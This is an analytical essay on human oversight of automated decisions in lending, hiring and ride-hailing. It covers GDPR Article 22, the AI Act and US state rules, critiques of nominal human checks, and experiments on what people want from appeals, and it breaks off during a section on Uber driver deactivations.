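# Human control over AI decisions in practice: override, review and accountability across sectors

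## What the rules promise when they require human control

Human control over AI decisions means that a person has some power over what a computer system decides about somebody else. Banks use such systems to approve credit, welfare offices to assess claims, employers to sort applicants, and hospitals to support diagnoses. The people affected often have no contact with the software. Legislators in Europe and the United States have responded to worries about errors and bias in much the same way, by requiring that a person be in charge of the system or at least able to intervene. Lawyers and engineers use the term "human oversight" for the general duty to monitor a system and step in when needed.

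The systems can be simple. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, includes both programs that follow fixed rules and programs that learn from data, since either kind can cause someone to lose a benefit. The practical question for the affected person, meaning anyone whose income, care, benefits, liberty or safety depends on the decision, is whether somebody could have changed the outcome and whether anybody ever does.

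### One loan refusal, from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, Ruth applies to her bank for a €9,000 loan to buy a used car, and the bank runs her application through scoring software from an outside company. Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Ruth scores 43 out of 100, below the bank's cut-off of 50, so the software recommends a refusal.

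That afternoon, before any letter goes out, a loan officer opens the file and looks at the recommendation. This is a prior check, and it mainly serves the bank, which loses money when it makes bad loans or turns away good customers. Ruth benefits if the officer catches a mistake, but she isn't there and can't tell afterwards how carefully he looked.

The software has mistakenly counted a debt that Ruth paid off last year. If the officer notices and approves her car loan before the refusal goes out, he overrides the system's output. An override lets the person who signs the decision act on his own judgement. Ruth would get her car and never hear about the error. In this example, the officer misses the error and the refusal goes out.

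Two weeks later Ruth writes to the bank and asks it to look again. This request is an appeal. A second employee, who has the power to change the outcome, then re-examines the case, which is called a review. Ruth is the only person certain that the debt is gone, and nobody hears from her until she appeals.

By the time the bank reverses its refusal, Ruth has taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. Somebody ought to explain what happened, answer for it and compensate her for the extra cost. Together, these duties make up accountability, and legal liability is one part of it. If the software mishandles repaid debts, other customers have had the same letter, and they too depend on somebody looking into the cause, since most of them have probably not complained.

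Neither the override rate nor the overturn rate on appeal is enough to show how often the software is wrong. Suppose it recommends 1,000 loan refusals in a month and loan officers depart from 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. Of the 980 people refused, 30 appeal and 18 win, an overturn rate of 60%. Those 18 are under 2% of the refusals, and people with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Nobody knows how many of the other 950 refusals were wrong. The officers may have overridden so few recommendations because the software was usually right, or because they had stopped checking.

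A human check is nominal if the person doing it lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. This is true of a loan officer who has forty seconds per file, sees the score but not the debts behind it, or needs a manager's signature to approve anyone who scores below 50. A review can be nominal for the same reasons.

### Rights that Ruth could use herself

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is the oldest of the current general rules and has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour,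 describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

So if the software refused Ruth with no meaningful human involvement, the refusal was a solely automated decision. The bank needs one of the exceptions, and Ruth can insist on a person. If the loan officer's prior check was genuine, Article 22 doesn't apply and she cannot use it to insist on anything. This is a slightly odd arrangement. The check that the bank carries out for its own purposes can cost Ruth the review that she could have asked for. A nominal check should not have that effect, but Ruth would have to show from outside the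 bank that the check was nominal, and all she has is a letter. (The EU's Court of Justice closed off one route around the article in its SCHUFA ruling, on credit scores that a lender buys in.)

The article may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, which AK Europa read as a move away from the general ban. The proposal would affect how the word "necessary" applies in the contract exception. Today a critic can object that automation was not necessary because a human could have decided Ruth's application. Under the proposal that objection would fail, and the bank could automate a decision that a person was also able to take. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention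 left as a formality. This is a forecast by a campaign group, though the incentive it describes is real enough.

In February 2026 the member state governments, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, produced a first draft that would have deleted the Commission's change, according to *Mitgliedstaaten gehen auf Abstand zu Plänen der EU-Kommission*, a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion. By 22 June the text had changed again. The preamble in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a marked-up draft, appears to restore the language of a right not to be subject to such decisions while keeping the Commission's point about contracts. It also includes a condition that where several automated methods would work equally well, the company should pick the least intrusive.

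The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October, in a press release entitled *Digital rulebook* (2026). Its effect on Article 22 is still unclear. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) covers the dispute over cookies and the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia against the text. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* is a fuller summary that describes the GDPR amendments at some length. None of the three mentions Article 22, so they don't show whether the June wording survived. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. Only then can the Council and Parliament negotiate, and until they finish, Ruth still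 has the rights that have applied since 2018.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which banned solely automated significant decisions with some exceptions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards, and the tighter restrictions apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The safeguards are similar to the earlier ones. The company must inform the person about the decision, let her make representations, and let her obtain human intervention and contest the result.

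Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act contains a detailed test of what makes human involvement meaningful. California's privacy regulator has written one, in regulations that companies must follow from 1 January 2027. The person must know how to interpret and use the system's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as having replaced the human decision-maker, and consumers get rights to notice and information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. The loan officer with forty seconds and no view of the debts would fail the second requirement. But if the officer met all three, the company would fall outside these rules, as in Europe, and Ruth would have no rights under them.

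Colorado's legislators instead created a right to "meaningful human review" after a decision goes against someone, also due to take effect on 1 January 2027. This seems to be what Ruth needs, but a company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it is not yet clear how much that phrase excuses. A lender with a few dozen appeals a month could hardly plead expense, but one with fifty thousand might try. The implementing rules are still in draft and a court order has delayed enforcement, so Coloradans may have this right for some time before anyone enforces it.

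The EU's AI Act adds one such right. Under Article 86, a person who is significantly affected by a decision and considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain clearly what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. Ruth could learn that the score led to the refusal, and perhaps that existing debts accounted for the score. She would then know what to put in an appeal, but the article does not oblige the bank to hear one.

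### Duties that the bank and its supplier owe a regulator

Ruth cannot invoke most of the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, here the software company, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

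Article 14 also requires that the people in charge be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias is easy to confuse with a nominal check, because in both cases the officer agrees with the software every time. In a nominal check he couldn't have done otherwise. An officer with automation bias has the time, the file and the authority to disagree, and has the proof of repayment in front of him, but still goes with the 43. More time per file would help with nominal checks but might do little about automation bias. It is also far from clear that being aware of the bias, which is all Article 14 asks on this point, makes people less prone to it.

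The AI part of the Omnibus has postponed the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, including those in Articles 14 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

If the date has passed and the bank has put an untrained officer on the job, it has broken Article 26. Ruth can complain to the authority, which can investigate and fine the bank, as regulators have fined Uber under data protection law, but none of this gets her application reconsidered. Rights that she can use herself can get her an answer about her own loan. However, they depend on her knowing that there is something to contest, and the EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system has dealt with them. A regulator can find the 950 customers who never wrote in, so a country with only one of these arrangements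 leaves some people out.

### Ben Green's objection

All of these rules rest on the idea that a person who looks at a system's output will improve the decision. Ben Green criticized that idea in a 2022 article on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. His central criticism is that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Green found no empirical evidence that human oversight improves decisions. He also argues that requiring it does damage because it "legitimize[s]" flawed algorithms, allowing an agency to adopt one it would otherwise struggle to defend and to avoid answering for the harm afterwards.

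Green was writing about governments, but the same mechanism applies easily to Ruth's bank, whose software mishandles repaid debts. If the software decided alone, a regulator who found the fault would presumably tell the bank to fix it or switch the software off. With an officer in place, the bank has the better defence that a trained employee looks at every file, and the fault remains. When Ruth complains, the obvious person to blame is the officer who approved the refusal, so the manager who gave him forty seconds and the company that wrote the code have little to explain.

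Wilson and colleagues call the sales version of this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and they blame part of it on the phrase "human in the loop". In everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop means passing on information without expecting them to act. In an engineer's control loop, readings come in from sensors and instructions go back to the machine. A company can use the phrase in the everyday sense while its customers understand it in the engineering sense. Wilson and colleagues also point to the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal that the Commission has since withdrawn, which left out systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a strong reason to claim a human in the loop without describing what that person did.

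Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better where it wasn't. These results undermine the assumption that a human check can only help, but they don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The survey compares each pair with its own stronger member, so a very good model paired with someone who worsens its decisions could still beat a mediocre model paired with someone who improves them. The survey also doesn't show that the pair does worse than the person working alone, which is often what the software replaced.

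### The smaller assumptions inside the large one

Green challenges one broad assumption, which is hard to test as stated. The EDPS breaks it into smaller assumptions that a bank or benefits office could check.

An AI system generally won't refer an uncertain case to a human unless somebody has built in a way for it to do so. Yet people assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will pass unusual cases to a human. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records that conflict with what the claimant declared. The system should alert an official and hand over the case. Without that feature, the official will see what looks like an ordinary result and treat it as one.

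Other assumptions concern the person overseeing the system. The main ones are that automation does not change human judgement and that this person has the authority to decide. On the first, the EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool called HART to classify suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the score. This suggests but does not establish automation bias, because officers would also frequently agree with a good tool, and the EDPS does not say how often they followed a score they had reason to doubt.

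Qualified people can be available to review an algorithm but lack the authority to change its use, as happened when Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used one to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help examine the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements.

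Operators can lack authority in practice even when the rules grant it. The EDPS notes that they hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Ruth's loan officer has the same reason to follow the score. If he approves her against it and she defaults, he is answerable for the loan, whereas if he rejects her, no one will find out whether she would have repaid.

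The EDPS rejects the assumption that human supervision is enough to stop a decision being automated in practice. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS considers the process equivalent to an automated one. It recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is operating on its own and design oversight accordingly. This is design guidance, and the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation. However, a court that adopted a similar approach would close much of the gap in Article 22, because the bank could no longer rely on the officer's presence alone.

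The EDPS also doubts that people and machines will naturally make up for each other's weaknesses. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, after an automated system unexpectedly pushed the aircraft's nose down and pilots struggled to override it. The EDPS attributes this partly to overreliance on automation. That label seems strange, because the pilots in its own account had come to distrust the system. Their problem was a lack of information and training.

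### When oversight can work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, responds to Green and accepts most of his complaint. It agrees that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. But it concludes that oversight, like other jobs, goes well when an organisation sets it up properly. The paper defines oversight as deliberate activity by people who monitor a system and intervene when needed, and it measures effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. By that measure, a person who conscientiously looks at every file but prevents no harm is not overseeing effectively.

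The conditions they set out are knowledge, time, information, motivation and the power to intervene. For Ruth's loan officer, knowledge means understanding credit and knowing that this software handles repaid debts poorly. Information means seeing the debts and their dates as well as the score. Power means that he can approve the loan without asking anyone. The laws cover these conditions only in part. Article 26 of the AI Act covers competence, training and authority. The California test covers knowledge, information and authority. Time is only implied, by words like "support" and "analyse". Neither covers motivation, although the officer's fear of putting his name to a bad loan may well decide Ruth's case.

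Gaube and colleagues also separate three levels of ambition for human control. At the lowest level, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the middle level, she detects individual errors and decides whether to override the system. At the highest level, she intervenes when the system is wrong and not when it is right, reliably enough that the two together do better than either alone. The survey by Vaccaro and colleagues is evidence against routinely expecting the highest level. It is much weaker evidence against the middle level, where the aim is to stop certain harms and a small loss of average accuracy might be acceptable.

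I think their most useful answer to Green, and the one that best withstands criticism, is about who does the overseeing.

The officer sees one file at a time, so he can't tell whether a wrong debt comes from a clerical error or a software fault. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a systemic layer, in which people review results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, in which people enforce legal and contractual rules. An analyst who noticed that most successful appeals involved repaid debts could get the software fixed, which would help customers who never appealed and make it harder for the bank to leave the blame with the officer.

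This is a framework with worked examples, and no trial shows that an organisation which meets the conditions gets better decisions. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood, and that in some settings oversight may be beyond human ability. Green's objection therefore still applies to any rule that assumes oversight helps, though the conditions give a regulator something specific to ask about. Time may be the hardest condition to meet, because it costs the most. At forty seconds a file, the bank's 1,000 recommended refusals take about 11 hours of staff time a month. At five minutes a file they take 83 hours, and the bank presumably bought the software partly to save those hours.

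## Experiments on what people want from a review

A bank that gives its officers five minutes per file instead of forty seconds will probably catch more mistakes, but its customers may also want to be heard. Ruth may want someone at the bank to listen to her side even if it still refuses her the loan. Psychologists have studied this wish since the 1970s as part of procedural justice, the idea that people judge a decision by the process as well as the outcome. People care whether they could give their side of the story (voice), whether the decision-makers treated them with respect, and whether the same rules applied to everyone (neutrality).

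Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) summarise some of this work in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* before testing it on job applicants. Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley reported in 1990 that people rated a procedure as fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to change anything. The usual explanation is that people judge from a procedure how the institution regards them, and a hearing shows them that it takes them seriously.

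The rival view is that people value procedures such as appeals only because they can correct mistakes, so an appeal would be worth very little if decisions were always right. If so, a bank could buy more accurate software and scrap its appeals, and customers would lose almost nothing they cared about. But if people value the hearing for its own sake, better software does not make up for losing it.

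Both views predict that people will say they like appeals, so asking people whether they like them cannot show which view is right. The views differ about what happens when the software gets worse. If people value appeals as a way to correct mistakes, they should value them more when the software makes more mistakes.

### Choosing between two hiring systems

Wang and colleagues tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options that differ in several features at once. The participants were 1,919 job seekers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and picked one from each pair. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they looked at the data.

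Each system had six features. One was who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among the applicants the AI lets through, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions. Another was the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, set at 10%, 20% or 30%. The other four were each either present or absent: a meaningful explanation, an option to ask for human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), a human re-review after rejection (the appeal), and a check by outsiders on whether the system treats groups differently (the independent bias audit).

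In one pair, the AI in System A decided alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decided and applicants got an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected 30%. Both offered an appeal and an opt-out, and neither had an audit. Someone who picked B might have done so for the human or for the explanation, so researchers can learn little from a single choice.

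The design avoids this problem by setting every feature at random. Across all 30,704 systems that participants saw, those with an appeal had nearly the same mix of error rates, explanations and decision-makers as those without one, so any consistent difference in how often people chose them must come from the appeal. Participants chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time and systems without one 42.3% of the time, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. The table gives this difference for the other features, and its right-hand column has the test of the two views.

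| Feature | Gain in chance of being chosen (points) | Change in that gain when errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | – |
| A human decides (both versions together) | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

On average, participants valued putting a human in charge about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. Such averages depend on how strongly people held their preferences as well as how many people held them, so they don't show what a majority wants. However, 77% of participants chose human-involved systems more often than AI-alone ones.

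The appeal was worth practically the same whether the system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten or three in ten. Because a small study can miss a real difference, Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count a difference as negligible if it was within 5 points either way. The appeal, the opt-out and the audit all met this standard, but human involvement did not. Its value changed in the opposite direction to what the error-correction view predicts, though Wang and colleagues give this little weight because the change is not statistically significant under another standard model.

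At the 10% error rate, the appeal added 15.0 points, while each percentage-point cut in the error rate added about 1.4 points. By this rough calculation, the appeal was worth as much as cutting the error rate by between ten and eleven percentage points, which is more than the entire 10% error rate. Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are not exchange rates, and nobody tested error rates below 10%. Still, it is hard to see how people could value an appeal this much purely as a way of rescuing qualified applicants.

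### Other reasons for a flat line

This counts against the simplest error-correction view, but it does not show that applicants care about being heard. Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. People may trust an appeal less as the system gets worse, since the same employer runs both. Or they may take the existence of an appeal as a hint that the system makes fewer errors than its stated rate.

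The format suggests another explanation. Average pay was £0.84 at about £10.22 an hour, which implies roughly five minutes per person for eight choices between two columns of six features. Participants might reasonably have counted the good features in each column and picked the column with more. For someone who counts this way, "Available" in the appeal row is worth the same whatever the error row contains, so the line would be flat because of how people fill in comparison tables. There is some evidence against carelessness, since 92% of participants could say afterwards that the error rate had varied and leaving out the hasty ones barely changed the results, but careful participants could also have counted features.

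Applicants may also want a review because they want to win. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer a human reviewer because a human seems easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Wanting to win is self-interested, but it differs from wanting errors corrected, because an applicant whom the software rightly rejected also benefits from a second attempt with someone she might persuade. The error rate on the screen covered only qualified applicants, and most people who don't get a job have lost out to somebody else, so a second attempt would be worth about the same at any error rate. The results are therefore as consistent with wanting to win as with wanting respect.

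Participants preferred an AI that only makes suggestions to one that screens applications first, but by just 3 points. The human can see every application when the AI only suggests, but when it screens first, the human never sees the ones it rejects and cannot rescue them. The gap also did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. These results count against the idea that applicants wanted a human to correct the AI's mistakes. Participants may not have cared about the difference, or they may not have noticed it, since both descriptions ended in "human decides". An employer could advertise either version as human involvement and get most of the goodwill.

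### Appeals after a human decision, and audits

Wang and colleagues also predicted that appeals and opt-outs would matter more when a human was already involved, reasoning that having a say matters more when a person in authority can act on it. The appeal did gain 2.5 points when a human was involved, but that difference disappears under the other statistical model. The opt-out gained nothing from human involvement.

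Job seekers in this experiment wanted an appeal at least as much when a human had already decided as when a machine had decided alone. It would have been just as plausible for people to want an appeal mostly after a machine's decision. Article 22 of the GDPR more or less rests on that assumption, since a genuine human check beforehand removes the right to demand a person afterwards. Judging by stated preferences, a prior check is a poor substitute for a review.

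The prediction about bias audits clearly held. People valued an audit about half as much as an opt-out and less than half as much as an appeal. New York City's law on automated hiring tools therefore relies mainly on the least popular item. It requires an audit and a notice explaining how to request an alternative process, but its implementing rules do not require the employer to provide that process.

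The ranking is good evidence of what makes a system acceptable to applicants, but only weak evidence of which safeguard prevents the most harm. A rejected applicant has good reason to rank audits last, because she can use an appeal herself, whereas an audit might help thousands of strangers and do nothing for her. Yet the customers in the bank example who never appealed would benefit more from an audit of the software than from a right they don't use.

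### Dignity and explanation in earlier studies

The hiring study leaves open what people find objectionable when a machine decides, and experiments from before the spread of chatbots help show this. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a small British city. The participants thought aloud about fictional cases in which a computer had turned someone down for a loan or a promotion, priced a driver's insurance, frozen a bank account or bumped a passenger off a flight. The title comes from a participant who objected that a score took no account of the actual ability of the man in one case. Others complained that there was no room for negotiation, or that someone who resembled past customers might have his own reasons for what had happened.

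Not every participant objected. One thought a rejected borrower had been treated fairly because the explanation told him what income he would have needed. Another doubted whether "fair" meant anything when a computer just follows instructions. But a good review could address several of the complaints, for example by giving people a chance to add facts and someone who can weigh them.

Binns and colleagues then tested four kinds of explanation online. The first listed how much each fact had counted for or against the person, the second said what would have had to be different to change the decision, the third described a similar past customer, and the fourth gave statistics for people of the same age or sex. Among 325 people who each saw only one kind or none, the kind of explanation made little difference to how fair they judged the decision to be. A separate group of 65 saw all four kinds,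 and their judgements differed clearly from one kind to another. They rated decisions explained by a similar past customer as the least fair. People may dislike being told about another customer's accident, for example, when they have asked about their own premium.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) included appeals in its experiment. The 267 participants read about Kim, who applies online for a loan to buy a house or go on holiday and is refused a few hours later. Some versions of the story explained the refusal. In some, a bank employee looked at cases in which the software was unsure. Depending on the version, Kim could not appeal, could appeal to the original decision-maker with new information, or could ask a different human to make a new decision on the same information.

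Explanations made people rate the information as fairer, and a right to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. The employee's oversight made no difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The version with the employee scored slightly lower on two of the separate questions, about consistency and freedom from bias. In free-text answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who already had the employee in their version, while 39 liked the idea of software removing human prejudice.

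The average ratings also hide how little the appeal gave people. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that Kim had a voice in the process was −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with a right to appeal to the original decision-maker, and −0.65 with a right to a fresh decision by a new person. An appeal helped a good deal, but people still thought, on balance, that Kim had no voice. The two kinds of appeal scored about the same overall, with a new person doing better only on whether the process was ethical.

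Wang and colleagues cite another loan experiment, from the 2022 paper *What's the Appeal?* by Henrietta Lyons and others, in which rejected borrowers seem to have cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. This is in slight tension with the 2023 finding that people prefer human reviewers, though people can prefer a human and still care more about getting a quick answer. Ruth might well choose a competent automated re-check tomorrow over a review by a sympathetic employee in six weeks, provided the re-check looked at her proof of repayment.

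### Why the studies disagree about the human

Job seekers valued having a human involved more than any other feature, but in Kim's loan study it did not improve participants' ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Their participants had to choose between options, while Kim's gave ratings. The human in the hiring study also made the decision, while the bank employee only supervised the software and saw the doubtful cases.

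A third difference is probably in what people could compare. The job seekers saw two systems side by side, while Kim's judges saw only one. The two online studies by Binns and colleagues differed in the same way, and the kind of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw several kinds. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in research by Nagtegaal. For complex tasks, people favoured a mixture of human and algorithm only if they saw it beside a purely human alternative.

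People affected by a decision rarely get to compare review procedures. Ruth sees only one bank's procedure and doesn't know what a version with a better appeal would look like. Side-by-side experiments are good at showing what people would choose if they could, but they probably exaggerate how strongly people would react to whether one feature is present in an ordinary case.

The 2025 study by Yurrita and colleagues found a more indirect role for the human. They interviewed 21 people who rent out property to tourists, then had 223 others read about a municipality looking for illegal holiday rentals, a case based on a system suggested in Amsterdam. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more capable and more benevolent than an algorithm alone. Those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest also tended to find the process fair. So a human may raise perceived fairness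 by changing what people think of the decision-maker. However, the researchers inferred this link statistically and did not vary the beliefs themselves.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to have changed people's preference for human involvement much so far. About three quarters of the job seekers in 2026 said an AI system had evaluated them before. Those job seekers valued human involvement about as much as the rest did, at 26.9 points against 28.2.

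### Imagined refusals and real ones

Nobody in these experiments lost a loan or a job. Binns and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study and add that the fictional people in it had no way to ask for a human review. The job seekers imagined their own applications, which is better than judging Kim's case, but no employer would read them.

The experiments keep participants at a distance from the outcome partly on purpose. People tend to call a process fair or unfair depending on whether they got what they wanted, which researchers call outcome favourability bias, and this can easily hide any effect of the procedure. Yurrita and colleagues used Kim to avoid this bias, and in both their study and that of Binns and colleagues, every participant read about a bad outcome. This makes the effect of the procedure easier to isolate but the experiments less realistic, because in practice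 people form their opinion of a review after it has gone for or against them. Older research suggests that procedure matters most to people who have lost, so a bad outcome may be the right case to study. The experiments still can't show how much a polite and thorough review would reduce Ruth's anger if the bank then refused her again.

The hiring study also left out the effort of appealing. Participants read that an appeal was available but did not have to find the form, gather documents, wait or worry about annoying an employer. An appeal that was hard to use or never answered would still have counted as "Available". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes such problems in a survey by Myers West, who asked 519 social media users about platforms' decisions to remove content. Some platforms had no review process. Where there was one, 230 of the users had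 appealed, and many had run into trouble. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and users complained that they never got an answer.

People can face much greater obstacles to an appeal than a confusing form. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews with people who had dealt with public services in the United States and India, covering the whole process from application to appeal. Participants needed an explanation to contest a refusal, but it was not enough. Some were afraid to challenge the authorities, and some lacked the legal knowledge. The researchers also question the assumption that a human review is enough to make an algorithmic process accountable. These people had something at stake, though interviews of this kind cannot measure how common their difficulties are. They do show that the people most in need of a review may be the least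 able to ask for one, a problem that an experiment with a free, one-click appeal leaves out.

Population surveys would help with the other weakness, which is that people on Prolific are not a cross-section of the public. The surveys that Wang and colleagues cite are about AI in hiring and at work. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make them. In 2025 Pew found workers more worried than hopeful about AI in the workplace. These surveys show broad unease, but they don't measure whether people would rather have an appeal, an explanation or no software at all.

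People may also put up with things they dislike. On a scale from one to five, job seekers in the 2026 experiment averaged 2.85 when asked whether an employer has the right to decide with AI, and 3.24 when asked whether they would apply anyway. A large number of applications is therefore weak evidence that applicants accept how an employer treats them. People who need housing benefit have even less choice, because they can't apply to a different welfare office.

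### Reassurance without better decisions

Adding a person to an automated process makes people more willing to accept it, and can do so even when the person improves nothing. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that oversight increases acceptance but limited evidence that it reduces the risks. According to the article, people are reassured because they assume a human will catch errors, consider their circumstances, explain the result, listen to an objection and answer for the decision if it goes wrong.

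Each of these is a belief about what a particular employee can do, and it may be false. Ruth's loan officer has forty seconds and sees only the score, so he doesn't know about the debt that caused the refusal and can't explain it. If he needs a manager's signature, Ruth can't persuade him to reverse it either. She may still feel better knowing that he looked. She may even decide not to appeal because she assumes, reasonably but wrongly, that a person would have spotted the problem. This helps explain Ben Green's complaint that oversight lends flawed algorithms legitimacy, since it reassures the people whose objections might have exposed the flaw.

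Human review can also make decisions less accurate while making them more acceptable. Suppose that software decides 100 applications and gets 10 wrong. A diligent employee reviews them all and corrects 5 of the errors, but also changes 6 of the decisions that were right, leaving 11 wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Sele and Chugunova whose title reports that putting a human in the loop increased uptake of automated decision-making but decreased its accuracy. They also cite an experiment by Dietvorst and others, published in 2018, in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast noticeably.

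Reassurance still has some merit. If people value a hearing for its own sake, an employee who listens properly has given them something, even if the answer is the same. A benefits office that applies a strict rule courteously is better than one that applies it rudely. But this defence holds only if the employee listens and is honest about what he can change. Most of the reassurance that In-Mind describes depends on people believing that he can do something for them. When he can't, they have been misled, and they could reasonably find that disrespectful.

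For the same reason, no survey of preferences can show that a review works. The 15.6 points in the hiring study measure how much people value the words "human re-review after rejection". The researchers deliberately said nothing about how good the re-review was. An employer would get the same points whether its reviewer read each rejected application properly and reversed a third of the decisions or quickly confirmed every rejection. To tell the two kinds of review apart, somebody would have to check a sample of the rejections that each reviewer upheld and count the qualified applicants among them.

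## Uber drivers whose accounts were deactivated by software

When Uber deactivates a driver's account, temporarily or permanently, the driver can't get rides through the app and immediately stops earning from Uber. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so Dutch courts and the Dutch data protection authority have spent several years working out who makes these decisions. Uber both develops and uses the software, so unlike Ruth's bank, it has no outside supplier to share the blame with.

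### From a signal to a blocked account

Abdifatah Abdalla drove for Uber in London. The app detected two attempts to sign in to his account, and Uber accused him of sharing it with someone else. He said that Uber gave him no evidence for this, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reports that the attempts came from two separate devices. Uber would see two devices if he had lent his account to an unlicensed driver or if he had bought a new phone, and a short conversation might have settled which it was.

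Uber also reported Abdalla to Transport for London, the city's transport regulator, and he lost his licence. Without one he couldn't legally drive for Uber's competitors in London either. In April 2021 a magistrates' court ordered the regulator to restore his licence.

That same week an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to take back Abdalla and five other drivers and to compensate them. Uber had given the drivers no further explanation and no right to appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This was a default judgment, given because Uber didn't contest the case, so nobody had tested the drivers' evidence.

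Uber looked for other signs of fraud. In the August 2026 Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling mentions drivers who seemed to have taken unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or to have accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Low passenger ratings could lead to a block even without any suspicion of fraud.

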